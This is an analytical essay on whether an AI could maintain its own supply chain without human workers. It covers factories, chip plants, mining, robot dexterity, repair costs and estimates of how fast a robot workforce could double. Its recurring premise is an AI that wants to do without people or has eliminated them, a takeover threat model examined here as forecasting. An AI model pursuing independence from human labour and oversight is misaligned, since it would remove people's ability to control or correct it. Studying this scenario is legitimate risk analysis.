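Even a factory that can run unattended for thirty days needs people to supply parts, take away finished robots, maintain the machines and prepare for new models. Fanuc employs thousands of people in all, and its suppliers employ more. A plant can run unattended for a shift or a month because people prepared everything beforehand.

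Robot arms assemble electric shavers at Philips's highly automated plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands. John Markoff, who visited for the New York Times in 2012, reported 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many workers as at a Philips plant in China. Writers on automation often give a lower figure for Drachten, saying that only nine people work there, checking quality. By Markoff's count, an AI that needed the factory would still need several dozen people per shift.

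Both factories also make a stable product in large numbers. Lights-out production works less well where products change often or materials vary, and both conditions are common at the small suppliers that Collier asked Cotra about.

### Chip plants and the companies that equip them

A leading chip plant can appear to run itself. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Small vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers in sealed pods between machines, the machines load themselves, and software routes the pods. Keeping people away helps protect the wafers, because skin and clothing shed particles that can ruin them.

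TSMC nevertheless had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024. Engineers there watch for small drifts in the process, adjust settings, bring new products into production and find out why batches fail. Technicians clean the machines and replace worn parts. Much of this work relies on the tacit knowledge that Lee worries about. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that the chip industry directly employed more than two million people worldwide in 2021.

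Each machine may run well alone for weeks, but a plant has many machines. If it had 1,000 and each needed a person once every 500 hours, someone would have to attend to one every half hour. So a plant could run unattended for an hour or a shift, slowly losing capacity, but not for months.

Restarting a chip plant after an interruption takes a lot of work. After a strong earthquake hit Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC evacuated some of its plants. The staff went back in, and the company said more than 70% of its machines had recovered within ten hours. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021 and took more than a month to get close to normal production, even though the buildings were intact and the staff were available. An AI running a chip plant with robots would have to handle both kinds of interruption, as well as ordinary faults.

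The chip plants also depend on the companies that make their machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. ASML had about 44,000 employees at the end of 2024, some of whom install and maintain the machines at customers' plants. People do much of the assembly by hand, since ASML sells only a few dozen of these machines a year, too few to justify an automated production line. By Lee's reasoning about small wage bills, this work would be among the last that a business would automate for its own profit.

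An AI could run existing lithography machines for some time with stored parts. It might also manage with older chips, which can be made with simpler machines that more than one company produces. It would be slower and less efficient, but it might still sustain itself.

### Mines, materials and transport

Some mines are already highly automated. In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains that carry iron ore, and staff monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. Mechanics still repair the trucks and change their tires, and crews maintain the track. A mine like this suits automation because it is large, has few visitors, and moves the same material along the same routes for decades.

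Other mines have hardly any machines. The International Labour Organization puts employment in mining at about 21 million. The World Bank estimated in 2020 that about 45 million people worked in small-scale mines, often with hand tools. Much of the tantalum in electronic components comes from mines like these in central Africa. An AI wouldn't have to automate these small mines, since larger mines elsewhere could also produce tantalum, though perhaps not enough at first.

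High-purity quartz is harder to replace. Most of the best comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Silicon makers use it in the crucibles where they melt silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped mining there in September 2024, and the main producer took about two weeks to restart, while crews repaired roads, power lines and a railway in the area. To restart the mines without people, robots would have needed to do those repairs as well as dig quartz.

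Transport also relies on both machines and people. Automated cranes and vehicles move containers at several large ports, and ships use autopilots on the open sea, but the world's merchant fleet still had about 1.9 million seafarers in 2021, according to the shipping organizations BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping. Their work includes maintaining the engines during voyages. Aurora, an American company, began driverless truck deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the truck maker's request. People also load and unload many of the goods. Chips are a small part of the transport problem because they are light and valuable enough to travel by air. The rest of the supply chain moves far more weight in steel, concrete, fuel, transformers and ore.

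The employment figures in the table are for whole industries, except those for TSMC and ASML, which count only each company's own staff.

| Layer | What machines do | What people still do | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Monitor equipment, move work off failed machines, patrol some sites; robots swap cables and reseat parts in trials | Most repairs, cabling, work on power and cooling equipment | About 2.3 million worldwide (forecast for 2025) |
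| Power and grid | Balance supply and demand, isolate faults, inspect some lines | Repair lines and plants, handle fuel, help restart the grid | About 400,000 in the United States |
| Construction | Drive piles at a solar site; repetitive outdoor work | Most wiring, piping, lifting and fitting | About 8 million in the United States |
| Chip plants | Carry and process wafers, schedule production | Maintenance, process adjustment, fault-finding, restarts | More than 2 million in the chip industry worldwide (2021), including about 84,000 at TSMC (2024) |
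| Chip equipment makers | Make many of the individual parts | Assemble, install and service complex machines | About 44,000 at ASML (2024) |
| Mining and materials | Drive trucks and trains at some large mines | Maintenance, repairs, and most of the work at small mines | About 21 million, plus some 45 million in small-scale mining |
| Transport | Move containers at some ports, steer ships, drive a few trucks | Crew ships, drive most trucks, load, unload and repair | About 1.9 million seafarers (2021), plus drivers and port workers |

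## What robots can do, and how long they last

Most of the jobs people still do in the AI production stack are repairs, adjustments and fitting work, in places that differ slightly each time. Robots can't do most of these jobs yet, which Cotra blames mainly on their software and Lee on their bodies. If the problem is software, a developer could copy a better model into every existing robot overnight, whereas fixing the bodies would require someone to design a better machine and then build millions of them.

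To judge between them, it helps to know what robots can do with better software but the same hands, what people can do when they operate clumsy robot hands remotely, and how long the machines last at work.

### From a camera image to a movement

Many developers of general-purpose robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produces movements. Google DeepMind built one such model, RT-2, in 2023. It started with a model that had already learned from images and text on the web, so the model could recognize a cup and had some idea of what a sink is for. The company then trained the model on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. At each moment in a recording, the model had to predict the operator's next action from the image and the instruction.

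A language model outputs words or pieces of words, so RT-2's developers had to write movements in that form. Each movement takes eight numbers. Three give the distance the hand moves in each direction, three give its rotation, one sets the gripper, and one marks the end of the task. The model divides each range of movement into 256 steps and outputs the number of a step as if it were a word. If the hand could move up to ten centimeters either way, one step would be about 0.8 millimeters. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of the model could repeat the cycle only one to three times a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup.

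Later systems work faster. Helix, a model the robot company Figure introduced in 2025, has two parts. The large part interprets the scene several times a second, and the small part adjusts the joints 200 times a second. The π0 model, from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, plans up to a second ahead. It starts with random numbers and refines them in a few passes into a smooth sequence of 50 movements.

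In all these systems, small errors add up over a long task. If a job takes 20 movements and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time, unless the robot detects and corrects its mistakes. At 99% per movement, the job succeeds 82% of the time.

### Unfamiliar rooms and tasks

Google DeepMind ran more than 6,000 trials of its robot model RT-2. It succeeded 62% of the time with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that weren't in the robot recordings it was trained on, compared with 32% for the previous model. The tasks were short, such as moving an object across a table, but much of the gain came from what RT-2 had learned from the web rather than from robot recordings.

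In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in sinks and laundry in baskets, and tried to make beds. Once the training data covered about 100 homes, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a robot trained in that home. Mobile robots doing housework supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other kinds of robots and from the web. This is good evidence for Cotra's forecast, which depends on skills carrying over from one setting to another.

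Outside tests found weaker performance. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a version of π0 in their own lab, and on average the robot got about 42% of the way through a task. It could pick up many unfamiliar objects, but it sometimes froze partway through a task. Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge, also in 2025, asked entrants to write software for 50 simulated household tasks, many of them several minutes long. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Simulated robots have no motors to wear out, so most of those failures probably came from the software. That fits Cotra's diagnosis, but it also means the software still needed a lot of improvement.

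How fast a robot learns a new job may matter more than how many it can already do. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model learned seven of eight new short tasks well enough to succeed more than 70% of the time, from at most 100 demonstrations each. Recording the demonstrations took between 15 minutes and an hour per task. That is little work for a job that thousands of people do, but someone would also have to demonstrate rare jobs, such as one that comes up twice a year in a single Chilean mine, and an AI without human supporters would have no one to do that.

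Robots can also improve by practicing. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a model that learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. On the hardest tasks, practice roughly halved the failures and doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. The gripper did not improve, so the whole gain came from software.

Figure's 2026 results are harder to judge. In January, it showed a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes a harder job at the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The newer Figure 03 robot takes parts out of containers, where they may have shifted or may partly hide each other, and puts each one in the correct slot of a cart. It has to move its feet while holding a part in both hands, then pull the heavy cart away.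 Figure calls this a first demonstration and gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the robot might have succeeded nearly every time or only occasionally.

Robot models are improving so fast that the 2025 scores are probably already too low. But none of these tests involved anything like replacing a pump.

### What a hand feels

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks predicts that this kind of training won't make today's humanoids dexterous, even if investors spend many billions of dollars on it. Brooks, a roboticist at MIT and a founder of iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published his argument in September 2025 (Edwards, 2025). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that he calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

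His argument starts with the successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each case, engineers had spent decades learning how to record the signal and keep the parts that matter. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out how much of a sound they could discard before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has done the same for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, most densely packed toward the fingertips, and muscles and tendons also sense force. A robot that learns from a video of someone buttoning a shirt can see the hand move, but the video contains almost none of the touch and force information that guided the movement.

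Brooks mentions an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, in which a person takes a match from a box and lights it. When an anesthetic numbs the person's fingertips, the task takes about four times as long, although the muscles still work and the person can see everything.

Brooks argues that the model lacks the data it needs because few robot hands have the sensors to collect it. Solving the problem would take better hands and a lot of practice with them, not just better software.

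Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, gave the usual reply that a camera can't do everything a human eye does, but self-driving cars make up for it with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A robot might similarly combine a pressure sensor with infrared and other sensors. Some makers are trying this. Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, according to Torka in BMW's press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. In the test with the imitation data center switch, a second camera roughly doubled the robot's success rate, so some apparent clumsiness is due to poor vision.

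A good enough mind can do delicate work with simple grippers and almost no touch, and surgery may be better evidence of this than any robot demonstration. Since 2000, surgeons have used Intuitive's da Vinci system to cut and stitch tissue through remotely operated instruments, most of which have two small jaws. For more than 20 years, the system gave them no sense of force, so they learned to judge the tension in a thread by watching the tissue move. In research labs, people have also threaded zip ties and inserted batteries with cheap two-fingered arms, by sight alone.

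However, the surgeons had a lifetime of experience touching things, and they worked in a bright, magnified view. A technician reaching behind a panel often can't see the bolt. Sensors in a robot's wrist can measure how hard the bolt is to turn, but the robot would have to learn what that measurement means, and it couldn't learn that from video. It could gather the data by practicing, as Physical Intelligence's robots did with coffee, if its hands lasted long enough.

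Johansson's numbed subject did light the match, but took four times as long. Robots that slow would ruin most factory owners, who could hire people instead. An AI that only had to keep its machines running might tolerate the delay, as long as faults came slowly enough for repairs to keep up.

Brooks himself expects plenty of humanoid robots in 15 years, but he thinks they won't look like today's robots or like people. He warns that today's two-legged machines aren't safe to stand near while they walk. That danger would matter much less in a plant with no people. His essay is therefore a strong objection to one way of building robot workers, but it is weaker as an objection to self-sufficient AI.

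### Eleven months at BMW

Figure's first trial at BMW is one of the few factory deployments with published hours. Reports differ on which robot did the work, but both companies say it was the older Figure 02. BMW says the trial lasted ten months, and Figure says eleven.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a robot that took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and set them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. It had to place each part within five millimeters, in about two seconds. It ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and walked more than 200 miles.

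The numbers are fairly consistent. At three parts per car, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cars. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so roughly the other half of the trial must have gone to setup, testing or standing idle. The robot averaged 24 loads an hour, or one every two and a half minutes, while BMW's cycle allowed 84 seconds. Figure doesn't say whether the robot was slow or spent much of its time waiting for the line.

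Figure lists targets of more than 99% correct loads and no human interventions in a shift, but doesn't report whether the robot met them. At exactly 99%, about 300 of the 30,000 loads would have gone wrong.

The trial also started small. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot had only practiced during off-hours until March of that year, and that a single robot was then doing the same limited chore in live production. Figure's chief executive had claimed in February that a "fleet" was doing "end-to-end operations". By the end of the trial, the robot had done much more work, but still only one chore.

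That chore is close to Lee's own example of a job that people would keep, which was bringing parts to a simpler machine. At BMW, the humanoid brought parts to the simpler welding arms. Figure 03's new job, filling carts for an automated train, is another that specialized machines can't do. BMW hasn't shown that a humanoid is cheaper than a worker for either job, but a job isn't safe from automation just because specialized machines can't do it.

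### Batteries, breakdowns and repair bills

Lee also worries that robots don't last. He said a prototype runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years.

Batteries seem to be the smaller problem. Figure claims the battery in its Figure 03 robot lasts five hours, and the small G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree runs for about two. UBTech, another Chinese maker, has shown a robot that changes its own battery in about three minutes. Even without battery swapping, a robot that works four hours and charges for one is available 80% of the time, so an owner would need only a quarter more robots than if they never had to charge. But many batteries lose a good part of their capacity after one or two thousand charges, which a robot working around the clock would reach in about a year. An AI with millions of robots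 would therefore need its own supply of battery cells.

Breakdowns are harder to assess because makers publish so little about them. Figure says its robot had "minimal hardware failures" at BMW. The forearm failed most often. It packs three directions of wrist movement and their electronics into a small space that gets hot. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables in the wrist and connected each wrist motor directly to the main computer. Machines become reliable through gradual improvements like this one, which engineers could make only because a robot had spent months at work.

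Figure doesn't give the time between failures or the cost of a repair. It delivered more than one robot to the plant and may have added their hours together, so the 1,250 hours don't show that one robot can last that long. Even if a single robot ran for all 1,250 hours, that is about seven months of full-time work. A person who works for 30 years puts in about 60,000 hours.

Many robot joints use strain-wave gears, which are compact and precise. Makers typically rate them for 7,000 to 10,000 hours at normal load, or about a year of continuous use.

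The effect of all this on cost is easy to work out:

cost per working hour = *P*/*L* + *C*/*M*

*P* is the robot's price, *L* its lifespan in hours, *C* the average cost of a repair and *M* the hours between repairs. The figures below are invented, with a price of $50,000 and a cost of $1,000 per repair.

| Robot lasts | Hours between repairs | Cost per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 hours | 40 | $65 |
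| 10,000 hours | 40 | $30 |
| 10,000 hours | 1,000 | $6 |

At $65 an hour, hardly anyone would buy the robot. At $6, it would be cheaper than a worker in any rich country, provided it worked about as fast. To get from the second row to the third, the robot only has to break down less often, not gain any new skill, which supports Lee's emphasis on repair.

The purchase price looks like less of an obstacle. Unitree began selling the G1 for about $16,000 in 2024, although it can't lift much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that robots doing real work might at best become about four times cheaper, because they can't keep shrinking as computer chips did. Such a drop would cut the first term of the formula to a quarter but might barely change the second.

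For an AI without people, labor and parts would matter more than money. Suppose a robot breaks down every 40 hours and another robot needs four hours to repair it. Repairs would then take a tenth of all robot labor, a heavy but bearable burden. Parts are a bigger problem. A million such robots running continuously would break down about 219 million times a year, and most of those repairs would need a new motor, gear, cable or sensor. The AI could keep the robots running only if it also ran the factories that make these parts.

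### Optimus goes into production

Tesla has the most ambitious plans for humanoid robots. Its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the production lines for its Optimus robot as still under construction. On October 21, the company told shareholders that production had begun in Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build two of its car models. It called the robots its first of production quality, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

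Tesla did not say how many robots it had built or give a price. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the first robots will go to an internal program called Optimus Academy, not to customers, and will collect training data there before working in Tesla's factories. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects deliveries to customers around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the wait to problems with the robots' hands, durability and AI, and says that XPeng and Boston Dynamics, which also make humanoids, face the same problems.

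Musk's list contains everything that Cotra and Lee disagree about. On the software side, he says Tesla has too little training data. Its cars send back recordings from millions of drivers, but no such fleet of humanoid robots exists. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he therefore wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots practicing in the Academy. The robots need data to become useful, but Tesla needs a lot of robots to get the data. A company with enough money can solve this problem by building robots that earn nothing at first. If future models learn from much less data, as Cotra expects, the company may not need so many robots.

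Tesla still finds the hands the hardest part of its Optimus robot's hardware. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that most of the robot's other mechanical and electrical design is stabilizing, but the hands need custom gears and must be durable. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits how many robots Tesla can finish. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* adds that the team is still working on reliability and service life, and that Musk expects this work to be finished by the end of 2027.

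Musk says Tesla will need at least a year, and perhaps somewhat more, to reach 20,000 robots a week, and that parts of the design are still changing, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. He has often missed his own deadlines, so his admissions of difficulty are more informative than his targets. If Tesla thought software was the only remaining problem, it would presumably have settled on a body by now. But it wouldn't be preparing to build robots by the thousand if it thought the body was decades from ready.

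### Robots shipped and robots at work

One market research firm put worldwide shipments of humanoid robots at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, while an industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone. If both figures cover the same six months, the two sources must be counting different things, because China's total can't exceed the world's.

The higher figure may include robots with arms and a torso on a wheeled base, or small models for schools and hobbyists. It may also include robots that have been built but not yet sold. Either figure could also be wrong, since makers have good reason to exaggerate.

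The International Federation of Robotics used a narrower definition and counted about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025. Research firms' estimates of all humanoid shipments that year ranged from about 13,000 (Omdia) to 18,000 (IDC). These figures are consistent if 39% to 54% of the robots went to industrial or professional buyers and the rest went to laboratories, classrooms, shows and homes. If the share stayed the same in the first half of 2026, about 7,400 to 10,300 of the 19,100 robots went to industrial or professional buyers.

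A robot that a business has bought may not be doing the business's work. Some of UBTech's largest orders have come from centers where people operate robots all day to record training data rather than to produce goods. Other robots are in trials like BMW's, with engineers standing by.

A few robots do ordinary paid work. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, has moved plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia since 2024 for the logistics company GXO, which pays for it as a service. By November 2025 it had moved more than 100,000 bins, though a good worker could move as many in a few months.

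Working robots are also slower than people. In January 2026, UBTech told the Financial Times that its factory robot was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

If half the robots that went to industrial and professional buyers in early 2026 do real work, and each does 40% of a person's work, together they would replace roughly 1,500 to 2,100 people on a single shift. The assumption that half do real work is a guess, and perhaps a generous one. The higher shipment count would roughly double the estimate. If the work were stacking boxes, the robots shipped in those six months could replace about one in ten thousand of the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess.

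### What would change their minds

Cotra asked Lee whether they should extrapolate, as people do with solar panels, if everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a human one and if production were doubling each year. Lee said that manufacturing costs do fall quite predictably once production starts to grow, but that this isn't evidence about repairs. Cotra said their disagreement over whether today's humanoids count keeps them from agreeing that a trend has begun.

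She would like to see a graph of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids that factories make. She expects the software to keep getting better at handling small surprises. If general-purpose robotics stagnated completely, she would forecast a later date for the robot route. Lee will pay particular attention to what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them.

There is no standard measure of how good a robot's hands are. One possible test is to give a skilled person 50 repair jobs, first with their own hands and then with the robot's hands by remote control, and compare the times. If the jobs took twice as long with the robot's hands, that would support Cotra's view of what limits robots, but if the operator couldn't finish most of them, that would support Lee's.

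The useful numbers on repairs are the hours between failures and the average cost of fixing one. Figure must know both for its robots at BMW. Its customers will soon have their own data, and some may be more willing than Figure to publish it.

Lee is watching for a sharp rise in the number of humanoids, but in the next year or two that could mislead him. Tesla could produce such a rise by filling its Academy with 20,000 robots that only practice. It would be more convincing if outside companies rented robots for a year, paid for the repairs and then ordered more.

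## How fast a robot workforce could multiply

Suppose a company had a few thousand robots that could do ordinary repair and factory work as well as a person. An AI that wanted to do without people would probably need millions. Human workers could build the rest, but the robots could also work in robot factories, and in the plants and mines that supply those factories, so each batch would help make the next.

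The *robot doubling time* is how long a stock of robots and the factories that make them would take to produce an equal stock. If it were one year and nothing ran short, a thousand robots would become about a million in ten years. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years, and at that rate the same growth would take sixty years.

That six-year figure comes from Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough Forethought note in which they also estimated the gains from AI-directed labor. They assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI that controls a robot as well as people control their own bodies. So their estimates apply only after someone has solved the problems with robots' brains and hands that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

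### Capital divided by output

One of their two estimates asks how long today's factories would take to produce as much equipment as they contain:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

A factory's value added is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could double in one year. If it added half as much, doubling would take two years.

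For American manufacturing in 2022, Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.1 years. Both figures should be in trillions, since $5.4 billion would hardly pay for one large chip plant. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the same question, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, values all private business equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the result, because both figures are off by the same factor. A table in the note also inverts the formula, but the worked examples use it correctly.

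Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the formula ignores human labor, which they put very roughly at half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect factories that run day and night to outweigh this. They also think superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

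Nearly all of the reduction comes from that last factor, which has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and Hadshar got it by lowering the sixfold gain they had estimated for AI-directed labor, so a mistake in that estimate would carry over. But their division leaves out compounding, because new machines would start making more machines before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear.

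### How soon a robot could pay for itself

The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar multiply this by three because a robot can work around the clock, and by two because an AI would direct it as well as the most productive workers. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and they use $100,000:

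doubling time = cost of a robot / yearly earnings = $100,000 / $240,000 ≈ 5 months

They consider this too fast, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory building and machines, because the owner can spread their cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too, and each year's output would have to pay for a complete new set, making this part of the cost ten times as large. Factories also take a year or two to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all.

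Davidson and Hadshar think these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Then they shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would do the mental work that now accounts for part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than the other one.

Wages are only a rough proxy here. They would fall if robots became common, and an AI with its own factories would care about how much labor and material it took to build a robot, regardless of market prices.

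The estimate also changes greatly for today's robots. At 40% of a person's productivity, about what UBTech claims for its factory robot, a robot working three shifts would earn $48,000 a year and take about two years to cover its price. But working around the clock would use up the rated life of many robot gears in 14 months at most. If the whole robot wore out with its gears, the stock would shrink, because each robot would fail before earning the price of a replacement. Even a robot that paid for itself in a year would earn the price of only 1.14 robots in its lifetime. Lee's point about repairs therefore applies to how fast robots could multiply as well as to their running costs.

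The note's main text says the initial doubling time might be "on the order of a year", but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". Forethought's forum summary says about once a year. The longer estimate is odd because it follows a list of reasons to expect a shorter time. But that list also includes the closest thing to real evidence, that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

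### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

Whether a robot workforce doubles every year or every few years makes a large difference over many doublings. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is about a thousand. That is ten years if each doubling takes one year, and twenty if each takes two.

Robots would probably also become cheaper to make. An *experience curve* describes how the cost of a product falls as firms make more of it, typically by a similar percentage each time their total output doubles. If robots and their factories took half as much work and material to produce, the same number of robots and factories could make twice as many new ones in a year, and the doubling time would halve.

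Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots, so they looked at other industries. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of output. In the chemical industry, it takes between one and ten. Computer chips have needed only about a fifth of a doubling, which is highly unusual. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot costs will halve after one to five doublings.

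At three doublings, starting from one year, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes six weeks:

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years

| First doubling takes | Years to 100 million, no improvement | Doubling time halves after every five doublings | Doubling time halves after every three doublings |
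|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 years | 20 | 15 | 10.8 |
| 3 years | 30 | 22.5 | 16.1 |

The improvement has to extend to everything the robots need. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of machine or building could hold back the rest if it got cheaper more slowly and had no substitute.

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses production data from 1947 onward to calculate how fast the American economy could copy itself if labor were free. He reports that this rate has more than halved. It fell over those seventy years because factory owners saved labor by installing more and more machinery. If robots made labor cheap, an AI could return to older methods that need less equipment. Binder estimates that this and similar changes could bring the doubling time down to between four and eight months, though he describes his estimate as a grab bag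 of uncertain effects.

Experience curves give strange results when extended far enough. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times as many as had been built when they wrote. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings of the robot population, it would be a few hours by the time the population reached that size. They compare this with animals that have brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they settle on days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots.

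Davidson returned to the subject in January 2026, in a Forethought podcast episode with the philosopher Will MacAskill. *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers the case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set. A listener replied that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturing back more than design has. Some readers of the original note objected that a superintelligence could do much better than biology, while one complained that robot factories need energy and raw materials, which would become very expensive once everyone wanted them.

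Weekly doubling would matter enormously in a war or an arms race, but much less for whether an AI could survive without people. Survival only requires that its robots make new robots faster than the old ones wear out.

### When the clock starts

Lee puts the time from a working prototype to 100 million robots at 10 to 20 years. If production starts from a stock of 100,000, that means doubling the stock every one to two years. Reaching his higher figure of a billion in the same time would take about 13 doublings of 9 to 18 months each. Lee argues for slow change, but he assumes about the same speed as Davidson and Hadshar do before any improvement.

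Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about when a robot workforce could start multiplying. Lee thinks this is decades away, while Cotra thinks a software update could start it with all the robots already in use.

Lee's timetable doesn't require robots to build robots. In its report on robot production, Epoch AI leaves out that possibility and assumes ordinary managers and workers. In its scenario, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Epoch AI finds that by the end of 2030, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At 10 million a year, they would make 100 million in ten years without further growth.

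The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If all of the world's current output went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, and more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand, because making reducers doesn't require the cleanliness or extreme precision of chipmaking.

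New factories would also take time. A Chinese company can build one in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, but comparable projects elsewhere usually take two years or more. Urgency can speed up production, but only to a point. During the Second World War, American fighter plane output, which had been growing 25% a year, nearly tripled each year, but the country still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

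Epoch AI estimates that plants making 10 million humanoid robots a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, a tiny part of the human workforce. The estimate doesn't include workers at the plants' suppliers.

### What an economy needs to copy itself

Dividing capital by output for manufacturing alone leaves out the industries that supply it. Factories buy electricity, ore and fuel, and the companies that produce these often need far more equipment per dollar of yearly output than factories do.

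Binder's series includes those industries. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. For each of 398 industries, Binder added how much equipment it owns and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then calculated the fastest rate at which they could all grow together if they reinvested everything, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. For an economy with a single product, the calculation comes down to

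*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, *a* the share of output used up in production, *k* the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. If *a* is 0.5, *k* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.1, then *g* is 0.61, and output doubles in ln 2/0.61, or 1.1 years. These inputs are invented to match the answer that *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives for the real American economy with free labor and current working hours.

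The table shows what happens to that answer as Binder adds more costs, assuming that plants run around the clock apart from necessary downtime.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores, and replacements for fossil fuels | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
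| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

In this model, robots hardly slow growth because they cost little compared with everything else the economy has to build. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would still double in 1.5 years, before counting the other costs. People's consumption slows growth most, but an AI that had eliminated people wouldn't have to provide for them.

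This supports a doubling time of one or two years, but the agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than it looks. They credit Binder with suggesting the capital-and-output approach to them, so the two results aren't independent.

Both also assume full automation. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did little to establish how likely it was. Binder says something similar. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are really predicting that machines won't take over all the work, and he allows that this prediction may be right.

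### Energy, ore and permits

The one-year figure is for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Today's American economy produces a lot of health care and restaurant meals and relatively few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to heavy industry while holding people's consumption at its present level.

Machinery and metals could double within months because they start from so little. Energy would take the longest of the main industries to double, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Binder finds that its first doubling would take about four years and its second roughly two more. The number of robots reaches the tens of millions within a few years and the hundreds of millions by the eighth year, slightly faster than Lee's ten years.

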